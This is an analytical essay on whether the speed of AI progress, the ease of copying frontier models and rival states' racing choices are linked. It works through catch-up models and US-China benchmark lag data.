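# Are the speed of AI progress, the ease of copying it and the strategy of rivals linked?

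## What are the three uncertainties, and what would it mean for them to be linked?

Governments that plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must guess at least three things: how fast the technology will advance, how easily others will copy a breakthrough, and whether rival states will race to make their own breakthroughs or wait and copy others. Different guesses favor different policies. For example, spending heavily on the most capable models makes much more sense if a lead lasts than if competitors can reproduce the result within months. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had about 15 percent.

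Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government before studying law, describe three uncertainties in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 27 January 2026). They ask whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, whether catching up with a breakthrough will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier (the most capable AI at a given date) or putting its resources elsewhere because it expects to be able to imitate later. Each question has two possible answers, so they arrange the combinations in a grid of eight possible worlds.

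| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | The authors' picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The US alone at the peak |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief US lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
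| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable US lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | An ordinary technology, like 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman argue that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from people assuming different worlds without saying so, and that planners should test each policy against several of them. The three answers may be linked, however. If fast progress made catching up harder, for example, or if the difficulty of catching up made China race, some of the eight worlds would be much more likely than others.

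### What the three terms cover

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters choose different start and end points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measured from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100 percent. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts with an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete. It ends with artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

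These three uncertainties are separate from the question of when advanced AI will arrive. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. That means a takeoff might begin earlier, but it leaves open how long the takeoff would last.

Sullivan and Feldman's first question also combines how fast AI advances with how far it gets. By superintelligence they mean AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" AI, which is uneven across tasks and eventually hits limits, at least for a while. The speed of progress at one point doesn't settle how far it will go. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using a quantity they call the returns to research effort, *r*. Suppose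 AI systems do all AI research. Better systems amount to a larger research workforce, which finds improvements faster, but each further improvement is harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the added difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is below 1, progress fades. The central estimates they cite, from three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

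But *r* may not stay at its current value, and progress accelerates only while *r* remains above 1. We can therefore infer something about speed from a value of 1.5 today, but very little about where progress will stop. In some simulations in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, superintelligence follows within months of fully automated research. In others, the explosion fizzles out until the developer gets more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI. A burst of progress could stop well short of superintelligence, while steady progress could reach it after decades. Neither case fits the grid well, so it is cleaner to let takeoff speed mean speed alone and discuss the ceiling on progress separately where an argument depends on it. The ceiling does affect copying, because a follower can eventually close even a large gap once the frontier stops moving. On this reading,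 Worlds One to Four combine a fast takeoff with a high ceiling, and Worlds Five to Eight have a low ceiling, however fast progress reaches it.

Replicability, or ease of copying, is how quickly and cheaply others can reproduce a capability once one developer has it. Sullivan and Feldman list several routes. A rival can steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine how the model behaves, or someone can leak them. A rival can also find cleverer ways to train on older hardware, or use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Proprietary hardware, institutional expertise, unusual datasets and a deep pool of talent are hard to copy. Replicability may therefore have no single level, since a country might find the model itself easy to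 copy but the chips and data centres behind it very hard.

Rival behaviour is whether a competing state or its firms race for the frontier or hold back and copy. Unlike the other two uncertainties, it is a choice, so it depends on what the rival believes. China could race toward a superintelligence that turns out to be impossible, or hold back from one that is a year away. A rival is also unlikely to do purely one or the other. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, calls China's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks) a "messy and still-developing mix". It finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that Chinese institutions may act differently from one another, but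 write that the system as a whole will still approximate either racing or not racing.

A state that is "not racing" for the frontier could still compete hard in other AI races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the two countries, including races to put AI to work in the economy and in national security. The grid also omits threats of sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns that a rival that expected to lose might make such threats instead of racing or following.

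### Correlation, cause and feedback

Two uncertainties are independent if learning the answer to one leaves the odds on the other unchanged, and correlated if it shifts them. A correlation can arise in several ways, most of which occur on a rainy morning in a city. Rain makes buses late, which is direct causation. Rain also brings out umbrellas, so umbrellas and late buses are correlated through a common cause, although neither causes the other. When buses run late, some passengers drive instead, and the extra traffic delays the buses further, which is feedback. What the passengers ate for breakfast is presumably independent of the rain and the traffic.

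If the three questions are independent, the probability of each world in the grid is the product of three separate probabilities. Someone who puts even odds on every question gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, for each world. Now keep the even odds but suppose, purely for illustration, that China races with probability 80 percent if AI is heading for superintelligence and 20 percent if it is not. China's overall chance of racing is still 50 percent (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). But Worlds One, Three, Six and Eight now have a probability of 20 percent each, and Worlds Two, Four, Five and Seven have 5 percent each. A link between two of the questions has made half the worlds four times as likely as the other half, without changing the odds on any single question.

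More generally, assigning probabilities to eight worlds takes seven numbers, because the probabilities sum to one and the eighth follows from the rest. Separate odds on the three questions provide three of the seven numbers needed. The other four describe how the answers are related, and can't be found by considering each question on its own, however carefully.

A correlation is useful to a forecaster whatever its cause. Rain brings out umbrellas and delays buses, so someone who sees umbrellas can sensibly expect a late bus. A government usually wants to know what will happen if it acts, and that depends on why the two things are correlated. Confiscating umbrellas, for example, would not make the buses any faster. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes forecasting from acting. P(late | umbrellas) is the chance of a late bus when one sees umbrellas, while P(late | do(umbrellas))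 is the chance when somebody hands them out regardless of the weather. Because rain is the common cause, the first is high and the second is just the ordinary chance of a late bus.

Fast AI progress and easy copying can have a common cause. When laboratories publish their methods, the whole field advances faster and imitators have less to work out for themselves, so the two would go together over a decade of open publication. Despite this correlation, slowing the frontier would not make copying harder, because anyone could still read the papers. A different common cause could reverse the pattern. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, a single plan leads to slow progress and easy copying. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier.

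In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because a 20 percent chance of an event gives them almost no information about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how a projected trajectory changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. That helps, but the answer to a conditional question may still not show what effect an action would have. Take "How far behind will China be if US export controls on advanced chips are tight?" If Washington tightens controls whenever it sees China closing in, tight controls will tend to coincide with a small gap, even if the controls themselves widen it. The same study cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities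 tend to collapse once policymakers put pressure on them.

Beliefs about the three questions can also be correlated for reasons that have little to do with AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and lasting dominance. Officials who absorbed all these ideas would expect speed, durable leads and rivalry to go together. Their agreement is weak evidence that the three are linked, because their beliefs may share a source. Not everyone accepts the whole set. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses China's record in other technologies to question the idea of a decisive advantage.

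### What the authors of the grid concede

Sullivan and Feldman recognise that their three uncertainties are linked. They write that China's choice between racing and holding back will partly reflect how quickly Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it thinks it would be to catch up. They add that US policy can make catching up harder or easier, particularly by tightening or loosening export controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes further in its two scenarios for 2028, in which the United States and its allies largely decide how easily China catches up.

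Sullivan and Feldman describe more links in their accounts of the individual worlds. In World Two China is not racing, but they expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight", which would bring World Two close to World One. In Worlds Three, Seven and Eight, easy copying discourages private investors, who see little profit in breakthroughs that others will soon have. Under World One, they mention the argument that once AI begins to improve itself, a lead could become self-reinforcing until nobody can catch up. They treat this as the extreme case of hard catch-up, not as a baseline.

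The grid shows none of this. Each of its eight cells has its own policy advice, with no indication that any is more likely than another. Readers are meant to choose a base case and estimate the odds themselves, "thinking probabilistically along each axis". This is defensible for a planning tool, and the authors say they are not trying to forecast which world will come about. But an official who follows the advice literally will end up with three separate probabilities. Without further information, the only way to get a probability for each of the eight worlds is to multiply them, which assumes the three uncertainties are independent, even if the official didn't intend to assume that.

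Replacing the assumption requires describing the six links between the uncertainties, one in each direction for each pair. There is already a conventional view on whether most of these links are positive or negative. Segal expects rapidly self-improving AI to widen the gap between the AI powers and their followers. Sarma and colleagues note that firms may spend heavily on AI more because falling behind a competitor would be catastrophic than because they think a transformation is near. If so, rivalry would speed up AI progress. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises another RAND paper in which proliferation could prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage and so remove one of the main reasons to race.

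In the table, a plus means that more of the first thing brings more of the second, and a minus means that it brings less. Signs multiply along a chain, so if speed makes copying harder, and a rival races when copying is hard, then speed encourages racing indirectly as well as directly. With the signs below, every loop reinforces itself. If all six links held, they would push toward World One or World Eight and away from the mixtures in between.

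| Link | Usual sign | Usual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed → ease of copying | − | AI that improves AI extends the leader's lead |
| Ease of copying → racing | − | A rival that can copy cheaply has less reason to pay for the frontier |
| Takeoff speed → racing | + | A rival fears permanent inferiority |
| Ease of copying → takeoff speed | − | Investors hold back when others can take the profits |
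| Racing → takeoff speed | + | Competitors spend more for fear of falling behind |
| Racing → ease of copying | − | The leader tightens export controls and guards its model weights |

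## Does a faster frontier leave followers closer or further behind?

A faster frontier can leave a follower further behind in capability but fewer months behind. The usual view is that a faster takeoff makes copying harder, because AI that improves AI extends the lead. Whether this is right depends partly on whether the lead is measured in capability or in time.

### Three ways to measure a lead

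The capability gap is how far the follower is behind the leader on some capability scale at a given moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

Suppose a leader gains one point a month on some test and a follower trails by six points, which is a calendar lag of six months. The leader then speeds up to three points a month, and after a while the gap settles at 12 points. The follower is now twice as far behind in points, but its lag has shrunk by a third, to four months. Whether the follower is closer or further behind depends on whether the gap is measured in points or in time.

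Catch-up time differs from the calendar lag because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy, so a follower that relies on copying slows down as it gets close. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses all three measures in a model of rivalry between two AI powers. In the model's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. A follower that is equally far behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

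The measures suit different decisions. A general worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs the capability gap, since defenses have to hold against what the other side has today. A regulator who has just seen a dangerous capability at the frontier needs the lag, which suggests when everyone else will have that capability. A government considering a pause for its own developers needs the catch-up time.

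### How long a takeoff lasts, and how long a lead lasts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that a fast takeoff favors a single project. In chapter 5 he asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and he compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. In past technology races the runner-up usually arrived months or a few years after the winner. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy or catch up, and several projects will probably advance together. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible for takeoffs of intermediate length.

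Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that a lead of a given length means a bigger technological gap when progress is faster. If a takeoff squeezed 20 years of ordinary progress into two, it would be of intermediate length by Bostrom's standards, and several projects might be in the middle of it at once. But a project with a six-month lead would have technology five years ahead at the ordinary pace of progress, which might be enough to win a war.

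Both arguments hold only if the calendar lag stays roughly the same when the frontier speeds up, so they depend heavily on what sets the lag. Bostrom compares lags from ordinary times with the length of an extraordinary takeoff. If Kokotajlo's six-month lag shrank to three weeks, the leader's extra technology would shrink from five years' worth to about seven months' worth.

### A follower that only copies

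In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published two models of how technology spreads. In the first, they assumed a fixed lag in adopting new technology, which was shorter where people had more education. The second model, in which the lag is a result rather than an assumption, has become a standard way to think about countries behind the technological frontier.

Suppose the frontier's capability, *T*, grows at a steady rate *g*. The follower does no research of its own and closes the gap by copying at a rate *c*, so its capability, *A*, rises at *c* × (*T* − *A*). A follower that starts far behind grows quickly at first, then slows as there is less left to copy, until it grows exactly as fast as the frontier. At that point *gA* = *c*(*T* − *A*), so the gap is *g*/*c* as a proportion of the follower's capability, and the frontier is 1 + *g*/*c* times as capable as the follower.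 The calendar lag is the time the follower takes to grow by that factor at rate *g*, which is ln(1 + *g*/*c*)/*g* years.

Suppose *c* is 1 a year, so the follower closes about 8 percent of the gap each month. If the frontier doubles once a year (*g* = 0.69), the gap is 69 percent and the lag is 9.1 months. If it doubles four times a year (*g* = 2.77), the gap rises to 277 percent, but the lag falls to 5.7 months. On this model, Bostrom and Kokotajlo would both overestimate the leader's advantage.

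Catch-up time, unlike the lag, rises when the frontier moves faster. This follower never fully catches a halted leader, because it closes only a share of the remaining distance, so we measure how long it takes to get within 5 percent of the leader's level. That takes about 25 months with the slow frontier and 32 with the fast one. Within a single model, then, quadrupling the speed of the frontier widens the gap, shortens the lag and lengthens the catch-up time.

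### A follower that also does its own research

Gan adds the follower's own research. In the simplest version, the leader gains *v* points a month on a capability scale. The follower gains *a* points from its own research and also closes a share *d* of the gap each month, the diffusion rate, by learning from the leader. Each month the gap grows by *v* and shrinks by *a* plus *d* times the gap, so it settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. The lag in months is this gap divided by *v*. If the leader halts, the follower needs ln(1 + *d* × gap/*a*)/*d* months to draw level. Catching up slows near the end because the follower has little left to learn from the leader and must rely mostly on its own research.

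With *d* = 0.1 a month and *a* = 0.2, doubling the leader's speed from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the gap from 3 points to 8, the lag from six months to eight, and the catch-up time from 9.2 months to 16.1.

In both models, a faster leader widens the gap because a follower learns faster only when it has more to learn. If the leader speeds up, the follower has to fall further behind before it can copy quickly enough to keep pace.

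They disagree about the lag for two reasons. The first is the follower's own research, which stays at 0.2 in the example while the leader's speed doubles. Copying has to supply all of the extra speed, so the gap has to more than double. If the follower's research also doubles, to 0.4, the gap settles at 6 points, while the lag stays at six months and catch-up time at 9.2. In this model, the lag gets longer when the leader has access to something that speeds up research and the follower doesn't.

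The other reason is how much a follower gains from being further behind. In Gan's equation, twice the gap produces twice the copying. Nelson and Phelps measure capability in a way that compounds, so twice the gap, counted in doublings, produces more than twice the copying. When *c* is 1, a follower one doubling behind grows at 100 percent a year, and a follower two doublings behind grows at 300 percent. If the frontier moves four times as fast, the follower therefore matches its speed after falling only two and a half times as far behind. At four times the speed, the frontier covers this larger gap in less time than it took to cover the original one.

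Nobody knows which model better describes AI. A follower that is far behind might learn a great deal from a frontier AI system, or it might lack the skill and equipment to use what it sees. The diffusion rate is also constant in both models, although faster AI progress could make copying easier or harder.

In Gan's version, the lag can never exceed 1/*d*, which is ten months in the example, however fast the leader goes. Catch-up time has no such limit. A very fast leader would therefore look only slightly further ahead in months than a moderately fast one, even though it could stop for much longer before the follower caught up.

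### What happens before things settle

These results describe where the gap and the lag end up, but a takeoff may be over before they get there. The table follows the example above from the moment the leader doubles its speed.

| Months since the leader sped up | Capability gap (points) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
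| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| Eventually | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.1 |

For the first five months the lag falls, even though the follower is losing ground on both of the other measures. This is because the follower is still working through the levels that the leader passed slowly before speeding up. The follower now passes them more quickly, with help from a leader that has moved further ahead. The lag exceeds its original six months only after about nine months. So one would expect the lag to fall early in an acceleration, even if the follower will end up further behind by every measure.

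In the full version of Gan's model, the leader accelerates. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would start with a gap of about 6 percent of the scale. When the leader finished, the follower would be less than halfway up, where the leader had been at month 12. This illustrates Bostrom's and Kokotajlo's point, provided that the lag holds.

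Gan calculates that the follower has a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month and that 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan derives both figures from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project chose by judgment for a worked example, and describes the result as "model-implied rather than directly measured". A slightly different lag would change the 81 percent considerably. In the simple version of the model, with the same 12-month catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

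### What happened when the frontier sped up

The frontier sped up once, in late 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year until early 2025.

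Both models predict that the gap widened. The model in which followers only copy predicts a shorter lag, while Gan's predicts an eventually longer one if followers' own research didn't speed up as much. Epoch's scores allow a rough test. The table compares five Chinese models, each the best in China when it came out, with the best US model available that day. The lower figure for the lag is the time since the US frontier passed the Chinese model's score, and the higher figure is the time since the release of the last frontier model that the Chinese model matched.

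| Chinese model | Released | Score | US leader's score | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 | 3.0 | about 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1 to 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 to 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5 to 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4 to 5 |

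The first two rows have the same gap, but the lag is 14 months in one and at most four in the other. This is mostly because the US frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, gaining less than two points between March 2023 and April 2024, rather than because Chinese developers became much better at copying. When the leader moves slowly, even a small gap in points means a long lag. That year is also the closest recorded case to a halted leader, so the 14 months a Chinese model took to match GPT-4 give an estimate of how long catching up takes. The estimate is crude because China's AI industry was also just getting started.

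Since late 2025 the gap has been wider than in the first two rows, as both models predict. The lag has been shorter than in May 2024, which seems to support Nelson and Phelps. But it also rose from under four months to about eight, then fell to about five, during a period when Epoch finds that the frontier advanced at a constant rate. A change in the frontier's speed can't explain those swings, and they are large enough to hide any effect that speed has on the lag.

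The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is about as wide as the gap.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from any country trailed the closed frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Between January and May 2026, it put this lag at four months, with a gap of 8 points.

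The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that speed lengthens the lag. The earlier period contains nearly two years of slow progress and one year of fast progress, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two. The four-month figure also depends on Epoch's lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag becomes six months. The Chinese average differs from the open-weight average at least partly because the Chinese analysis used a different rule for ties and because the best open model in mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, was American.

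### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was the largest open-weight model to date, and its performance started a debate about whether China had caught up. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

The next day, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the results depended heavily on the index. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score. Epoch later raised that score by almost two points, but it still falls between the same two US models, so the estimate doesn't change.

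The two indices weight benchmarks differently. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's method estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives more credit for the difficult ones. Kimi K3 was strong at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never do so on Epoch's.

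Those calendar lags are backward-looking. scaling01 also makes a forward-looking estimate of how long after the announcement of a US model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese model will equal it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its estimated score on Epoch's index was 161. On Moonshot's own trend, the company would reach that score 8.6 months after the announcement. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it would take 11 months. Both figures are longer than the backward-looking lag because the gap in scores is bigger. Kimi K3 came out more than three months after the announcement, and at Moonshot's rate of nearly 14 points a year, the remaining five or six points would take about five more months.

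This forward-looking figure assumes that US developers keep advancing and that Chinese developers keep learning from them, so it is still not a catch-up time in Gan's sense. Gan's model would predict a longer wait if US developers stopped.

### Tests that the developers had not seen

The main US government estimate comes from the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the US frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind.

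CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used questions that were not public. On public mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model was almost as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one of them. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent against 78. The most natural explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, which Epoch AI gives as a reason why its own estimates of open models' lag may be too short. Epoch's index is consistent with CAISI's results, which might otherwise be suspect because CAISI is an agency of one of the two competitors. The index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier.

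CAISI's other evaluations mostly rank models. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but was behind the leading US models. In July 2026, it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but was also behind the US frontier.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and only for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. In a second test, with 41 known flaws in browser software, the best US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes don't give a lag in months, but the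 coding and hacking results create very different impressions of how far behind the model was.

### The gap in percent

Many news reports give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026, up from 0.4 percent in February 2025. In a separate series from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent, also a record low, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

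These figures are hard to interpret. Stanford's comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, in which the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two ratings means anything. In March 2026 the leading US model was rated 1,503, so the 2.7 percent gap was about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer it about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the models. Percentages also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader is improving.

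Ratings from the same kind of leaderboard allow a broader test because they cover hundreds of models over more than two years. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled.

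This is hard to reconcile with either model, because the frontier was moving faster over those years and the gap should have grown. One possible explanation is that the diffusion rate rose by more than the frontier's speed did. Another is that the leaderboard doesn't separate very good models well, since ordinary users' questions may be too easy to reveal the difference. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because the gap between the United States and China has widened since early 2025 on Epoch's index, which gives extra credit for hard benchmarks.

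Raman and colleagues also found some support for the models' shared assumption that followers improve faster when they are further behind. They looked at 12 developers and eight categories of task, such as coding and creative writing. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points there. Their checks suggest that random error in the ratings doesn't fully explain this. The figure isn't a diffusion rate, because it is per release, not per month, and it includes gains the developer made by working harder on its weaknesses as well as anything it learned from rivals.

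### Why the data can't yet decide between the models

The frontier's speed has changed only once, which is too little evidence to establish how speed affects the lag. Reasoning models caused that speedup, but they were also a new method that others could copy. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's first. The lag was unusually short at that point, perhaps because the frontier had sped up or perhaps because this particular idea was easy to reproduce, and one episode can't separate the two explanations.

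US policy was changing over the same period. In late November, seven weeks after China Daily reported a record low of 3 percent, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The two reports are compatible, since China Daily gave a current percentage and Ahmed a possible future lag. But if the lag reaches nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the speed of the frontier and how much from the controls.

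The public record also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from that date increases Moonshot's lag from 8.6 months to ten. Six weeks is a modest correction at the present pace, but during a fast takeoff, a leader that used its best systems mainly for its own research could get far ahead in that time. None of these indices would show the lead until the models came out.

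## Does it matter whether progress comes from computing power or from ideas?

The source of progress matters less than whether rivals can share in it. AI developers can improve their models by using more compute, which means buying chips and building data centres. They can also find better ideas, such as model designs, training methods and ways of choosing data, that get more out of the same compute.

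At first sight, whether progress comes from ideas or computing power seems to affect both how fast it is and how easily it can be copied. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, while a new training method requires no construction. Ideas also leak, because researchers talk, publish and change jobs. Progress from ideas should therefore be faster and easier to copy than progress from computing power. That would count against the usual view that a fast takeoff makes copying harder.

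Some cases fit this argument. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's first reasoning model. If both figures are right, DeepSeek followed OpenAI's idea within months with a tenth of the compute.

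### Shared ideas help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why ideas that everyone can use don't necessarily close the gap. It examines how much performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute, which rises when chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. For example, training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

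Efficiency gains have an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where every developer, including the leader, can do more with the same budget. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has something better.

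Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both budgets stay fixed, and both always use the same algorithms. The follower reaches the leader's present level once algorithms are ten times as efficient. That takes 25 months if efficiency triples every year, and 12 months if it rises tenfold a year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore cuts the follower's time lag by about half, but the leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) is always ten times the follower's.

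This calculation doesn't depend on the gains coming from ideas. If chips became ten times cheaper for both sides, the follower would catch up with the leader's present level in the same way. Ideas also don't help the follower if they stay secret. Suppose the leader's algorithms improve tenfold a year, but only a threefold improvement reaches the follower. The follower then needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level, and by that time the gap has grown from tenfold to 125-fold. Progress in this example is fast and comes entirely from ideas, but it is hard to copy.

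Developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, acknowledges that secret improvements could slow them considerably. In its model, they still catch up in the long run as long as the field continues to share some progress. But if the takeoff lasts only a year or two, they may not catch up before it ends.

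A ceiling on performance helps followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later gains in efficiency barely improved the leaders' results but let everyone else match them. If AI performance also has a ceiling, as in Worlds Five to Eight, the access effect will continue after the performance effect has mostly ended.

### Some ideas work better with more compute

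A follower that learns all of the leader's ideas may still gain less from them if it has less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every scale. The main exception was the transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. Its advantage over the design it replaced grew as developers used more compute.

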